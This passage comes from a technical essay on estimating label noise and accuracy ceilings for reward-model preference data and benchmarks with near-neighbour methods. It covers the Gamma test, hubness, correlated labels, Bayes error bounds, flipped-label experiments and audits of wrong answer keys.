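| Search queries | 31.9 | 51.4 | 81.4 |

All these figures are far below the number of components in the vectors, which supports the reply. But the Gamma test looks promising at the low end of their range and hopeless at the high end. Halving the squared distance between near neighbours takes about 42 times as much data at 10.8 dimensions and nearly two trillion times as much at 81.4.

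A developer could choose the instruction with the lowest dimension, or shorten the vectors. Tsukagoshi and Sasano kept only the first eight of gte-Qwen2's 3,584 numbers and lost very little accuracy on five classification tasks, which included film reviews and toxic comments. Performance fell faster on search and on judging similarity, where finer distinctions matter. Choosing between two responses to one prompt probably depends on fine distinctions too. This is a serious problem for the reply, because meeting one assumption makes the other harder to meet. Fewer dimensions bring neighbours closer, which helps with density, but continuity requires an embedding with enough detail to separate a sentence from its negation, or 20% from 5%.

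A comparison also contains two responses, so it can vary in more ways than a single text. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) had language models rewrite one medical text and estimated the dimension of the variation among the results. The estimates ranged from 10 to 21 for one model and from 4 to 32 for another, depending on how much randomness the model used. If each response varies independently in 20 directions, the two vectors joined end to end vary in 40, before counting differences between prompts. Subtracting the vectors instead may reduce this number, because both responses may vary in the same directions. In 40 dimensions, the factor for 100,000 comparisons is 0.56, and halving the squared distance takes about a million times as much data.

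The estimates themselves may be too low. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) tested TwoNN and a related maximum-likelihood method on data of known dimension. Both underestimated it, and the shortfall grew drastically as the true dimension rose. They also argue that nearly every layer of a neural network limits how far it can stretch distances, so it cannot raise the intrinsic dimension of the data. Yet the usual estimates rise in the early layers of most networks, including the language models they examined, so the estimates cannot be following the true dimension, even with a constant bias.

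*Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) cautions that estimates also depend on the choice of embedding model. One of the paper's measures can vary from run to run because it uses random subsamples of the data.

For the Gamma test, though, the true dimension matters less than how distances behave at the dataset's actual size, which a developer can measure directly. The test already calculates the mean squared distance to each neighbour, and the ratio of the tenth neighbour's to the first's shows how narrow the fitted range is. Repeating the neighbour search on a random half of the data shows how quickly neighbours get closer as the dataset grows. Halving the data should raise the nearest neighbour's squared distance by about 19% in eight dimensions, 7% in 20 and 3% in 50. Neither check tests continuity, and a few very short distances can distort both, so a developer should remove near-copies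 first.

### Comparisons that are neighbours to many others

High dimensions also cause hubness, in which some points become near neighbours of very many others and some become near neighbours of none. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) describes the usual way to detect it, which is to count how many other points have each point among their k nearest neighbours, then check whether a few points have very high counts. *GICDM* (2026) uses two summary measures, the average count among the top 1% of points and the share of points with a count of zero. Both rise with the number of dimensions, even for data drawn from a simple bell-shaped distribution.

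Low dimensions are safer because a point can be the nearest neighbour of fewer other points. The directions from it to those points must be at least 60 degrees apart, and at most six such directions fit in a plane, 12 in three dimensions, 240 in eight and 196,560 in 24.

A hub's single label enters the Gamma test's averages many times. If p(x) were 0.7 everywhere and 1,000 hubs were the nearest neighbours for half of 100,000 comparisons, the standard error of the disagreement rate would roughly double, from 0.16 to 0.33 percentage points. That error is still small, but hubs may also be poor matches for the comparisons they are paired with.

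With difference vectors, a few comparisons are likely to be the nearest neighbours of most others. In high dimensions, two unrelated difference vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the squared distance between them is about the sum of their squared lengths. The shortest vector in the dataset is therefore the nearest neighbour of almost every other vector. The shortest vectors come from comparisons between nearly identical responses, which are either near-ties or cases where one small edit determines the label. Scaling all difference vectors to the same length would remove this effect of length, but a trivial change of wording would then count as much as a large difference in content. A developer can at least count how often each comparison serves as a neighbour and repeat the test with only mutual neighbours, which are pairs of comparisons that are each among the other's nearest.

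### A test on real text with known noise

Running near-neighbour estimators on real preference texts whose noise is known from another source would settle the dispute. In the closest existing check, *Beyond Images*, Zhu and colleagues tested three estimators of label-flip rates, one based on neighbours and two on trained models, on text and tables with about 30% of labels flipped. The error was about 0.1 or more in 57% of the tests. With two classes, an error of 0.1 means that the estimated flip rates were off by ten percentage points on average, and assuming that every label was a coin flip would have given an error of only 0.2. But randomly flipped labels don't closely resemble disagreement between annotators, and none of the texts were preference comparisons.

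Datasets with repeated labels allow a better test. MultiPref has four labels per comparison, enough to measure the disagreement rate to within about one percentage point. A researcher could keep one label per comparison, run the Gamma test on several embeddings and compare the results with the directly measured rate. The dataset is small, with about 10,000 comparisons, but in 20 dimensions the squared distance between neighbours would be only about 25% larger than in a dataset of 100,000.

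For larger datasets, a researcher could use a reward model to compute a label probability from the full text of each comparison, then draw artificial labels from these probabilities. Ashiya and Malik's control instead draws labels from a smooth function of the inputs, so it tests density but not continuity. With the reward model, the labels' noise variance would be known exactly, and the probabilities would not depend on the embedding under test. However, the small edits that sharply change a reward model's preference differ from those that sharply change a person's. Reward models can miss a wrong word, as the example from *RM-Bench* shows, and *reWordBench* (2025) found that changing a few words without changing the meaning can reverse a reward model's preference. Researchers should therefore use human labels to decide the question wherever enough of them exist.

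Either test should cover several dataset sizes, since the estimate could match the known value by chance at one size. If the estimate keeps approaching the known value as the dataset grows, the neighbours are too far apart. If it levels off at a different value while the neighbours are still getting closer, the embedding has probably lost information that annotators use, or the label probability changes too steeply for a dataset of any realistic size.

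## Whether the estimate is a bound, and in which direction it errs

A near-neighbour estimate of the accuracy ceiling can err in either direction, so it is not a bound. If neighbouring texts are too far apart, or the embedding drops details that annotators respond to, the dataset looks noisier than it is and the estimated ceiling is too low. The estimate would be a lower bound if these were the only faults, but neighbouring labels in preference data sometimes agree for reasons unrelated to the text, which raises the estimated ceiling.

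### How distance and embeddings add apparent noise

Suppose one annotator labels comparison x and another independently labels its neighbour x′, with label probabilities p and p′. The labels differ if the first is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse, so the probability that they differ is

p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p) = p + p′ − 2pp′.

Adding and subtracting p² and p′² turns this into

p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′) + (p − p′)².

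The probability that two neighbours' labels disagree is the sum of their noise variances plus (p − p′)², where p and p′ are their label probabilities. Half of this is the formula behind the Gamma test. The squared term can only add to the disagreement. If two annotators disagree about the same comparison 27% of the time and neighbours' label probabilities typically differ by 0.25, neighbours will disagree about 33% of the time, which lowers the estimated range for the ceiling from 73–84% to 67–79%.

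The mean of the two noise variances matches the dataset's average only if every comparison serves as a neighbour equally often. Suppose many comparisons with p = 0.3 share one nearest neighbour with p′ = 0.1. Half their disagreement rate is 0.17, which is below their own noise variance of 0.21. Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003), in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error*, remove this problem by rearranging the pairs so that each point is the neighbour of exactly one other. The rearrangement increases the sum of squared distances by at most a factor of four. If the labels are independent, the expected value of half the disagreement rate is then at least the noise variance.

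Information lost in the embedding has the same effect as distance, because it can only raise the Bayes error. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues, 2020) proves this for any transformation of the inputs. One of its examples is the absolute value, which maps −2 and 2 to the same point. If those two inputs had opposite labels, no classifier could label both correctly after the transformation.

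Suppose half of the comparisons in a preference dataset have probability p = 0.9 of being labelled 1, the other half have p = 0.3, and the embedding cannot separate the two groups. A model that reads the text can reach 80% accuracy. A model given only the embedding has just the average probability, p′ = 0.6, to work with, so it predicts 1 every time and reaches 60%. The noise variance rises from 0.15 to 0.24. More data would not help, because p and p′ differ even when neighbours are at distance zero.

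Rimanic and colleagues also show that the embedding raises the Bayes error by at most 2√Q, where Q is the mean squared error of the best available reconstruction of p(x) from the embedding. A typical reconstruction error of 0.1 gives a Q of 0.01, which allows a rise of up to 20 percentage points. A developer cannot calculate Q on real data because that requires knowing p(x).

### What the raw disagreement rate establishes

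If the labels are independent, the accuracy ceiling is at least one minus the neighbours' disagreement rate, apart from sampling error, however far apart the neighbours are. This is because copying the neighbour's label is itself a way to predict. For comparison x, the copied label is wrong with probability (1 − p′)p + p′(1 − p). This is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so it cannot be below the smaller of the two, which is the Bayes error for x. A poor embedding or a neighbour shared by many comparisons weakens the bound but does not invalidate it.

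Suppose neighbours disagree on 27% of comparisons and a reward model scores 65%. The developer can conclude that a score of at least 73% is possible, so the model has room to improve. If the model scores 78%, the developer can learn very little from the disagreement rate about whether it can improve further. The upper end of the range, 83.9%, was calculated by assuming that two labels of the same comparison also disagree 27% of the time. If the neighbours are distant, two such labels may disagree much less often than that, in which case the ceiling would be much higher.

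The upper limit on the ceiling can be far too low, as it was for the IMDB film reviews. *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (Renggli, Rimanic et al., 2021) scored the one-neighbour estimate separately for being too high and too low, on a scale where random guessing scores about 1. With one common embedding, the estimate scored 0.25 for too high and 0.01 for too low. A score of 0.25 corresponds to an estimated Bayes error of about 16%, which means neighbours disagreed on roughly 27% of reviews. From that rate, a developer would have put the ceiling between 73% and 84%. The best published model already classified 96% of the reviews correctly, so only the lower limit held.

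### Labels that agree without being predictable

Both conclusions so far depend on neighbouring labels being independent. If they have covariance c, meaning that the average of yy′ exceeds pp′ by c, the identity becomes

half the disagreement probability = mean noise variance + ½(p − p′)² − c.

Any positive covariance therefore makes the data look cleaner than they are. It can also cancel the effect of distance, so a plausible estimate may result from two large, offsetting errors.

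Suppose, for example, that an annotator ranks responses A, B and C to one prompt, and the developer stores the ranking as separate comparisons. A and B have similar embeddings, so "A against C" and "B against C" are near neighbours. If all three responses are equally good and the annotator ranks them at random, nobody can predict a new annotator's choice better than a coin flip. The noise variance is then 1/4, and two independent labels would differ half of the time. But the two labels from one ranking differ only when C is ranked between A and B, which happens one time in three. The covariance between them is 1/12, and half the disagreement rate is 1/4 − 1/12, or 1/6. A developer who treated the labels as independent would put the ceiling between 66.7% and 78.9%, although the true ceiling is 50%.

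The next table adds two cases. In the first, 70% of annotators always prefer the brief answer, as in the earlier example, but now 40% of nearest neighbours come from the same annotator. In the second, two annotators disagree 27% of the time, but 20% of comparisons have an exact copy in the dataset with the same label.

| Source of agreement | Neighbours that disagree | Range this implies | Correct value |
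|---|---|---|---|
| One random ranking | 33.3% | 66.7–78.9% | 50% |
| Same annotator for 40% of neighbours | 25.2% | 74.8–85.2% | 70% |
| Copies of 20% of comparisons | 21.6% | 78.4–87.7% | 73.0–83.9% |

In the first two rows, the true ceiling is below the whole range, so even the lower limit is too high. A model might still reach the higher figures if the developer splits comparisons at random. Half of a ranking can then end up in the training data and the other half in the test data, and the model can use the first to predict the second. It would lose that advantage with new annotators.

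Copies bias the Gamma test even more, because they lower the first point on its graph and the fitted line extrapolates that drop to zero distance. For the settings in the last row of the table (ten neighbours, 20 dimensions and no change in p(x) between neighbours), the first average falls from 0.135 to 0.108 while the others stay at 0.135, and the intercept falls to about 0.07. Doubling the intercept gives a disagreement rate of about 15%, when the true rate is 27%. Near-copies, such as two prompts that differ only in a name, have a similar effect if the same annotator labelled both.

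### Errors that everyone shares

If every annotator overlooks the same false sentence, they all choose the wrong response, so p(x) is 1 and the noise variance is zero. A consistently wrong dataset therefore appears to have no label noise. The ceiling is correct for predicting these labels, but a model that reached it would have learned the mistake. Repeated labels don't reveal the error either, because a second annotator would make the same mistake.

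The three-neighbour method cannot detect shared errors either, because Zhu and colleagues assume that annotators make mistakes independently and choose the true label most often. If most annotators mislabel a whole class of comparisons, the method treats the wrong label as the true one and counts the annotators who labelled them correctly as noisy.

Labels from an AI judge are especially likely to have this problem. A language model run with fixed settings usually gives the same verdict each time and treats similar texts alike. If the judge always prefers the longer response, nearly all neighbours will agree and the estimated ceiling will be close to 100%. That is the ceiling for imitating the judge, and it could be far above the ceiling for predicting people. Ushio and colleagues list the bias of language models used as annotators as one reason estimated label probabilities can be distorted.

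*AlpacaFarm*'s (2023) experiments suggest that leaving out label noise changes how a reward model behaves. *AlpacaFarm* used simulated annotators, flipped some of their labels at random, and looked for overoptimisation, in which selecting responses for ever higher reward eventually makes them worse. Label noise was the most important factor in producing it. Of the flip rates tested, 25% was the lowest that produced overoptimisation, and 17.5% did not. A near-neighbour test on the unflipped labels would have correctly found little noise, but a developer could have wrongly concluded that human labels would be just as clean.

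People can also come to share judgements by talking to each other. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion may have corrected real mistakes, and the discussed comparisons may have differed in other ways. Still, 95% agreement would imply a ceiling of at least 95%, which needn't hold for annotators who weren't part of the discussion. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) similarly warns that when the same people's judgements are used to train and evaluate a model, success shows that the model fits those judgements, but not that they capture what the developer cares about.

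### Corrections that go too far

Developers usually correct the raw disagreement rate for its upward bias, but each common correction can overshoot. The Cover–Hart conversion takes the highest accuracy ceiling consistent with the disagreement rate, which can be almost 11 points too high when that rate is 27%. In Snoopy, Renggli and colleagues rely on the distance between neighbours and the information lost in embedding to offset this possible overestimate, but both shrink as embeddings improve and the possible overestimate remains.

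Conversions for larger groups of neighbours can overcorrect more, making the estimate too low. In the FeeBee study, Renggli and colleagues converted the error of a k-nearest-neighbour vote using the weaker bounds available for k above one. On CIFAR-10, the score for estimates that were certainly too low rose from 0.00 with one neighbour to 0.15 with nine. On IMDB, it rose from 0.01 with one neighbour to 0.17 with three. The larger vote had less random error, but the conversion still lowered its error rate as though much of that random error remained.

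Taking the lowest estimate from many embeddings biases the result downward, because some estimates are low by chance. Suppose 15 embeddings are equally good, the disagreement rate is 27% and the test set has 872 examples, as in the film-review dataset SST2. Each estimate then has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the lowest of the 15 would average about 2.6 points below the true rate. The bias would be smaller in practice because all the embeddings use the same test labels. A developer can avoid this bias by choosing the embedding on one half of the test set and reporting its estimate on the other.

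The Gamma test's line underestimates the noise when disagreement rises slowly at first and then faster with distance. This would happen if comparisons formed small clusters with the same p(x), so that only the more distant neighbours fell in another cluster. Suppose ten averages lie at squared distances of 1 to 10. The first five are all 0.135, the true noise variance, and the rest rise in steps of 0.01 to 0.185. The least-squares line has an intercept of 0.118, which gives a disagreement rate of 24%. The nearest neighbours alone would have given the correct 27%. A curve that flattens with distance makes the intercept too high instead, so a developer who reports only the intercept cannot say which way it errs.

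### Why no estimator comes with a guaranteed speed

One might hope for a better estimator that avoids all these problems given enough data. Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999), in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, proved that no estimator can promise how soon. Their theorem concerns examples drawn independently from a distribution in which the input is a natural number and the label is 0 or 1. Let φₙ be any sequence of estimates of the Bayes error L*, each computed from n examples, and let aₙ be any sequence of positive numbers that converges to zero. Then there is a distribution for which

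the expected value of |φₙ − L*| ≥ aₙ for infinitely many n.

The sequence aₙ can fall as slowly as one likes. So for any estimator, there is at least one distribution for which the error does not stay below 1/log n, even for large n.

A simple example, separate from the proof, shows why the ceiling is hard to estimate. Suppose there are a billion equally likely inputs and the developer has 1,000 labelled examples. In one world, every label is a fresh coin flip, so the ceiling is 50%. In the other, a single coin flip permanently set each input's label, so the ceiling is 100%. The data can help distinguish these worlds only if the same input appears twice, which happens in about one dataset in 2,000. Any estimator must therefore be wrong by about 25 percentage points or more, on average, in at least one of the worlds.

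Devroye and colleagues extended the theorem to the noise variance in 2003. In the construction behind the 1999 proof, p(x) takes only the values 0, ½ and 1, so the noise variance is exactly half the Bayes error and just as hard to estimate. The same mixture of unanimous and evenly split comparisons puts the ceiling at the bottom of its range.

The theorem is compatible with the convergence proofs by Devroye in 1981 and Devroye and colleagues in 2018. For any fixed distribution, the error goes to zero as the dataset grows, but without further assumptions nobody can say how large the dataset must be to bring the error below a given level.

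A guaranteed rate is possible again if p(x) is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that there is a limit on how fast it can change. The 2003 paper's rearranged pairs then give an expected error of order n^(−1/2) in three or four dimensions and n^(−2/d) in five or more. *Two-Sided Exponential Concentration Bounds for Bayes Error Rate and Shannon Entropy* (2013) makes the same assumption and gives a finite-sample guarantee in which the error shrinks at about N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. However, one label per input cannot confirm the assumption, because in the example with a billion inputs, a smooth p(x) of one half everywhere would fit the data as well as one that jumps between 0 and 1 at every input.

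If copying a neighbour's label matches independent test labels 73% of the time, the ceiling is at least 73%, apart from sampling error, however irregular p(x) is. But one label per input can't rule out a higher ceiling without an assumption about how smooth p(x) is, because the labels might follow an exact rule that the sample is too sparse to reveal. Repeated labels avoid this problem because any disagreement between them is about the same input.

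### Checks an analyst can run

**Inject known label flips.** If an analyst replaces a random share ρ of 0/1 labels with coin flips, the noise variance N should become

¼ − (1 − ρ)²(¼ − N).

With N = 0.135 and 20% of labels replaced, the estimate should rise to 0.176. An estimate that misses this line suggests a bug in the code or a large random error. As in the FeeBee tests, the check can't show whether the starting value was right, because estimates from distant neighbours or neighbours with copied labels also follow the line.

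Flipping labels can also reveal errors in other estimators, such as those based on votes among several neighbours. If a share ρ of binary labels is replaced with random ones, the Bayes error must be at least ρ/2, so any lower estimate is wrong. The best known model's error also gives an upper limit, but this limit is loose when no model is very good. For a dataset where the best reward model scores 72%, any estimate between 20% and 36.8% would pass with 40% of labels replaced. Renggli and colleagues found that a vote among neighbours got a perfect score on Yelp, even though it clearly failed to follow the expected change, because the best known error there was 27.8%.

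A trained reward model cannot replace the estimator in this check, because the response to flipped labels varies between models. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference data. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap for a model with 86 million parameters, but it took about 33% to halve the gap for a model with 2 billion parameters. When half of the labels were swapped, which leaves no signal, the scores still correlated with response length.

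In a plot of the estimate against sample size, a falling curve usually means that the neighbours are still too far apart. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because extra data barely bring neighbours closer in high dimensions. If the distance between neighbours were adding 6 percentage points to the disagreement rate in 50 dimensions, it would still add about 5.8 after the dataset doubled, and random error would hide the change.

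Copied labels can also make the curve fall. In the dataset where 20% of comparisons have a copy, a random half of the data includes the copy of any such comparison only about half the time. The disagreement rate is 24.3% on the half and 21.6% on the whole, so the curve seems to be heading below 21.6%, although the true rate is 27%. An analyst can detect this by sampling whole groups, which keeps all copies of a comparison or all comparisons from a prompt together. The copies then have the same effect at every sample size, and a difference between this curve and the one from sampling individual comparisons is a sign of correlated labels.

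If the labels are independent, every embedding gives a valid lower limit for the ceiling, and the embedding with the lowest disagreement rate gives the tightest limit. If the rates differ widely, at least some of the embeddings lose information or arrange it badly. Rimanic and colleagues found drastically different nearest-neighbour accuracies on Yelp among embeddings of the same dimension, so dimension alone is a poor guide. They suggest fitting a logistic regression to each embedding. If two regressions fit the label probabilities about equally well, the embedding whose regression has smaller weights is likely to be better for near-neighbour methods, because smaller weights mean that p(x) changes less steeply. Similar rates across embeddings are weak evidence that the embeddings are right, since they may all miss the same negation or wrong digit.

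An analyst can exclude neighbours that share a prompt, an annotator or a ranking with the comparison. In the random-ranking example, this raises the disagreement rate from 33% to the correct 50%. On real data, part of any rise will come from the remaining neighbours being further away. Comparing related and unrelated pairs at similar distances separates the effect of distance from that of relatedness. Excluding neighbours does not help with errors that all annotators make, and an analyst cannot exclude neighbours with the same annotator if one AI judge labelled everything.

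**Relabel a sample of neighbour pairs.** This is the most informative check, though it costs money. For each pair, someone who labelled neither comparison labels both. The analyst then calculates three disagreement rates, for example:

| Labels compared | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Original labels of the two neighbours | 25% |
| New label of one neighbour, original label of the other | 33% |
| New and original labels of the same comparison | 27% |

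The last two rows differ by the average of (p − p′)², so the distance between neighbours adds 6 percentage points to the estimate. The first two rows differ because the original labels were correlated, which lowers the estimate by 8 points. The original estimate of 25% was close to the true 27% only because these errors nearly cancelled. This check separates the two errors more directly than any of the earlier ones. A thousand pairs require 2,000 new labels, which should be enough to detect differences of this size.

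Relabelling still assumes that the new annotators judge as the old ones did and do not share their mistakes. Using a different group of annotators helps with shared mistakes. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, hired labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time and with the researchers 73% of the time, give or take 3 points. If the labellers had shared many errors that the researchers did not make, they would probably have agreed more with each other than with the researchers. An error common to both groups would not show up in these figures, and detecting it requires an outside standard, such as a program that checks arithmetic.

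## Comparing the ceilings with trained reward models and benchmark scores

An estimated ceiling is a prediction about models that nobody has trained yet, so a trained model can refute it. If a model scores A on enough held-out comparisons, the accuracy ceiling is at least A, apart from sampling error. By the Cover–Hart inequality, the score also limits how much annotators can disagree:

D ≤ 2A(1 − A).

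If a model scores 85%, the disagreement rate D therefore cannot exceed 25.5%. The best published model scored 96.2% on the IMDB film reviews, so D cannot exceed 7.3% there, and the near-neighbour estimate of 27% was far too high.

Trained models can show that a ceiling estimate is too low, by scoring above it, but they cannot show that it is too high, because a low score may only mean that the model is weak.

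### Reward models and human agreement

The ceiling is at least 1 − D, the rate at which two annotators agree, so a good reward model can score above 1 − D without using any information the annotators lacked.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites agreement figures from early work on RLHF of 73% for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, and 76% for an earlier summarization project. The corresponding ranges for the ceiling are 73.0–83.9% and 76.0–86.1%.

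The more recent *IsoVRBench* (2026) allows a direct comparison between people and models. It tests video reward models on pairs that differ by a known intervention, such as fewer generation steps, and scores people on 45 of the same pairs per intervention. The table shows two of its results alongside those from the studies of research reports and travel plans described earlier.

| Comparisons | Source of the test label | People | Best model |
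|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | Majority of three experts | 71.4% | 65.7% |
| Travel plans | Majority of three experts | 71.7% | 60.3% |
| Videos, fewer generation steps | Known intervention | 84% | 80.5% |
| Videos, weaker generator | Known intervention | 98% | 89.6% |

For the reports and plans, the "people" column shows agreement between two experts. For the videos, it shows how often people chose the answer that the intervention implies.

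None of these models beat the human figure. The two video results in the table are inconclusive, because each gap is within the error from rating only 45 pairs. People beat the best model by more than that error on every other intervention in *IsoVRBench*. On two interventions that reuse frames, the median reward model scored 39.8% and 47.7%, worse than guessing, while people scored 93% and 100%. Because people judge these pairs almost unanimously, label noise cannot explain the models' failures on them.

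People agreed much less when they compared ordinary outputs. The same researchers collected three rounds of judgements on 240 comparisons between video generators they had trained, and agreement averaged 59.4%. That puts the ceiling for a single judgement between 59.4% and 71.7%. A reward model that scored 70% would be near the ceiling on those comparisons, but far below the ceiling on the pairs with a known flaw.

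Researchers can also raise the ceiling by choosing which comparisons to keep. After the three-day retest described earlier, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on comparisons that participants had marked "much better". Participants repeated those choices more often, which raises the range for the ceiling from roughly 68–80% to 74–85%. The same model should also be more accurate on the selected comparisons.

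When a study does not report agreement, a second model can still show room for improvement. *DualEval* (2026) scored two reward models on the same human preferences, after removing ties.

| Domain | Comparisons | Proprietary model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

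The public model scored 57.3% on coding, but the proprietary model's score shows that at least 16 points of the shortfall could be avoided despite any label noise, give or take sampling error. In mathematics, a score of 87.5% implies that D is at most 22%. But with only 120 comparisons, the true accuracy could be as low as about 82%, which would allow a D of 30%.

One model has already passed a near-neighbour ceiling: BERT's score on BeaverTails, reported earlier, was 1.6 points above the estimate.

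### Flipped labels in training and in testing

Noise in the test labels lowers the highest score a model can expect. Noise in the training labels makes the best predictor harder to learn, but usually leaves that predictor unchanged. Suppose a researcher flips a random share ρ of the labels. A comparison with label probability p then has a new probability p′, where

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(p − ½).

With 30% of labels flipped, a p of 0.8 becomes 0.62. The first response is still the more popular one, so a model with enough training data would make the same predictions as before. If the researcher flips the test labels instead, a model with accuracy A is expected to score

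½ + (1 − 2ρ)(A − ½).

At a flip rate of 30%, a score of 75% falls to 60%, and better training cannot recover the loss.

Shen and colleagues measured the effect of noisy training labels on four public preference datasets, using reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their original accuracy. Their predicted probabilities moved towards one half, as the formula implies, but accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward. On UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets, the average gap between the model's confidence and its success rate fell from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the model had been overconfident.

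These percentages make the losses look small because guessing already scores 50%. If a model's original accuracy was 70%, guessing would keep 71% of it. Keeping 95.4% would mean scoring 66.8%, while keeping 78.9% would mean scoring 55.2% and losing about three quarters of the advantage over guessing. The 78.9% came from Llama2-7B on HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues suspect that HH-RLHF was already noisier, because the confidence of models trained on it collapsed sooner. If p is only 0.6, flipping 30% of the labels reduces it to 0.54, which is hard to distinguish from an even split.

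A large dataset can partly compensate for this loss of signal. At a flip rate of 30%, p′ is only 40% as far from one half as p was, so detecting the same preference takes about six times as many labels (1/0.4²). The flips are therefore roughly equivalent to discarding 84% of the dataset. Shen and colleagues found that 10–25% of HH-RLHF, depending on the model, was enough to reach 95% of the accuracy from the full dataset. This redundancy makes it less surprising that the other three models kept 89–93% of their accuracy on HH-RLHF.

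*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaced some training labels with random ones and left the test labels unchanged. The test set was RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs. The last column of the table gives the score we calculate the original model would have received if the same share of test labels, rather than training labels, had been random.

| Labels replaced at random | Noise in training, measured | Noise in testing, calculated |
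|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 75.7% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 67.2% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 58.6% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 50.0% |

Small differences in the measured column may be due to chance. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels by one step on the seven-step preference scale, scores ranged from 80.8% to 84.6%, and the noisiest data produced the highest score. The difference at 75% is much larger. Training on those labels still produced a useful model, but a test set with the same noise would have made the original model look only slightly better than guessing.

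A developer who can afford only a limited number of repeated labels should therefore consider collecting them for the test set first. This argument applies to random noise. If annotators consistently prefer longer answers to correct ones, the majority label changes, and more training data will teach the model that preference more reliably.

### Why neighbours cannot check an answer key

Many benchmarks score models against an answer key instead of a preference. Near-neighbour methods fail on such keys because similar questions often have different answers. For example, "17 × 24" and "17 × 25" are almost identical as text, but their answers are 408 and 425. A neighbour test would count this difference as noise.

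Multiple-choice letters make this worse because the order of the options is arbitrary. If a benchmark's makers shuffle four options, the correct letters of two questions differ three quarters of the time, however similar the questions are. With D = 0.75 and four classes, both ends of the Cover–Hart range are 25%, the accuracy of random guessing. The estimated ceiling would therefore be the same for a perfect key as for random labels.

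If we instead pair each question with a proposed answer and label the pair correct or incorrect, changing a single digit can reverse the label, as minimal edits can in preference data. Neighbours are useful mainly when two entries ask the same question in different words and their answer keys conflict.

The ceiling also means something different for benchmarks with an answer key. The key gives each question one fixed label, so the Bayes error is zero even if many of the answers are wrong. A model that predicted the key's mistakes could score 100%, but developers usually want to know what a model would score if it answered every question correctly.

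### The score of a perfect solver

A perfect solver is marked wrong only on questions whose answer key is wrong. If these make up a share e of the benchmark, it scores 1 − e. With 5% of keys wrong, it scores 95%.

For an imperfect model, let a be its accuracy on questions with a correct key, and let c be the share of wrongly keyed questions on which it gives the key's wrong answer. Then

score = a(1 − e) + c·e.

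A perfect solver matches every correct key (a = 100%) and no wrong keys (c = 0%), so it scores 95% if 5% of the keys are wrong. A model with a = 99% and c = 60% scores 97% on the same benchmark, although it makes more mistakes.

Contamination can produce a high c. If the benchmark's questions and answers were in the training data, the model may have memorised the wrong answers along with the right ones. A model can also learn a systematic mistake from training data labelled by the same process as the benchmark. Because a cannot exceed 1, a score S above 1 − e implies that c is at least (S − 1 + e)/e.

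Benchmarks that run a program to grade each answer have a similar limit, where e is the share of tasks on which the grader rejects correct solutions. A grader that accepts incomplete solutions doesn't lower a perfect solver's score, but it can raise the scores of other solvers. An audit therefore has to record which kind of fault it finds.

### Audits of labels and keys

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. They used trained models to flag suspect labels, then showed flagged examples to five crowd workers each. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it, and about half of the flagged labels failed this check. The estimated error rates averaged 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to 10.12% for a collection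 of quick drawings. These rates are lower bounds because the workers checked only flagged labels.

The audit found 2.9% of IMDB labels wrong, so a perfect reader would score at most about 97%. The best published model's score of 96.2% is consistent with this ceiling.

Subtracting an error rate from 100% assumes that every wrong label has a clear replacement. Of the 2,916 errors in ImageNet, most workers agreed on one different label in only 1,428 cases. In another 597, both the original label and the suggested one applied. A perfect solver might still get credit for some of those images, depending on which object it named.

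Northcutt and colleagues also found that, on mislabelled images, larger image models matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and matched the corrected labels less often. The larger models had learned the labelling process's systematic errors, which raises c without any leak of test answers. Correcting the labels did not change the model rankings on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet a 6% rise in the prevalence of mislabelled images would have put a smaller model ahead of a larger one.

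A stated ceiling can rest on little evidence, as a recent speech dataset shows. *TamilEOT* (Santhoshkumar, 2026) contains 18,485 pauses from Tamil telephone calls, each labelled by whether the speaker had finished. The first labels came from simple rules. One listener then judged 197 clips without seeing the labels and agreed with only 70.1% of the labels. Agreement was 44.4% on clips that the rules had marked unfinished because the pause fell inside a transcript segment. The rules labelled pauses by whether the speaker went on talking, while the listener judged whether the sentence was complete. Repeating the rules would have produced the same labels, so a consistency test would not have detected this mismatch.

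An AI model that listens to audio agreed with the same listener on 97.5% of the clips, and it relabelled the original pool for $5.69. Santhoshkumar estimated that the new labels were 97.1% accurate on the test set. This is a weighted average of the estimated accuracy on the 62.3% of test clips where the old and new labels agreed (99.3%) and on the 37.7% where they conflicted (93.5%).

This figure depends on about five disagreements in 197 clips, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 94% to 99%. It may also be slightly too high, because Santhoshkumar chose the AI labeller from seven candidates using the same 197 clips, and corrected three of the listener's judgements after all seven had contradicted them. Santhoshkumar warns against treating 97.1% as a hard ceiling. But the best speech model scored 86.13%, so even a ceiling of 94% would leave it about eight points to gain.

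### Two coding benchmarks

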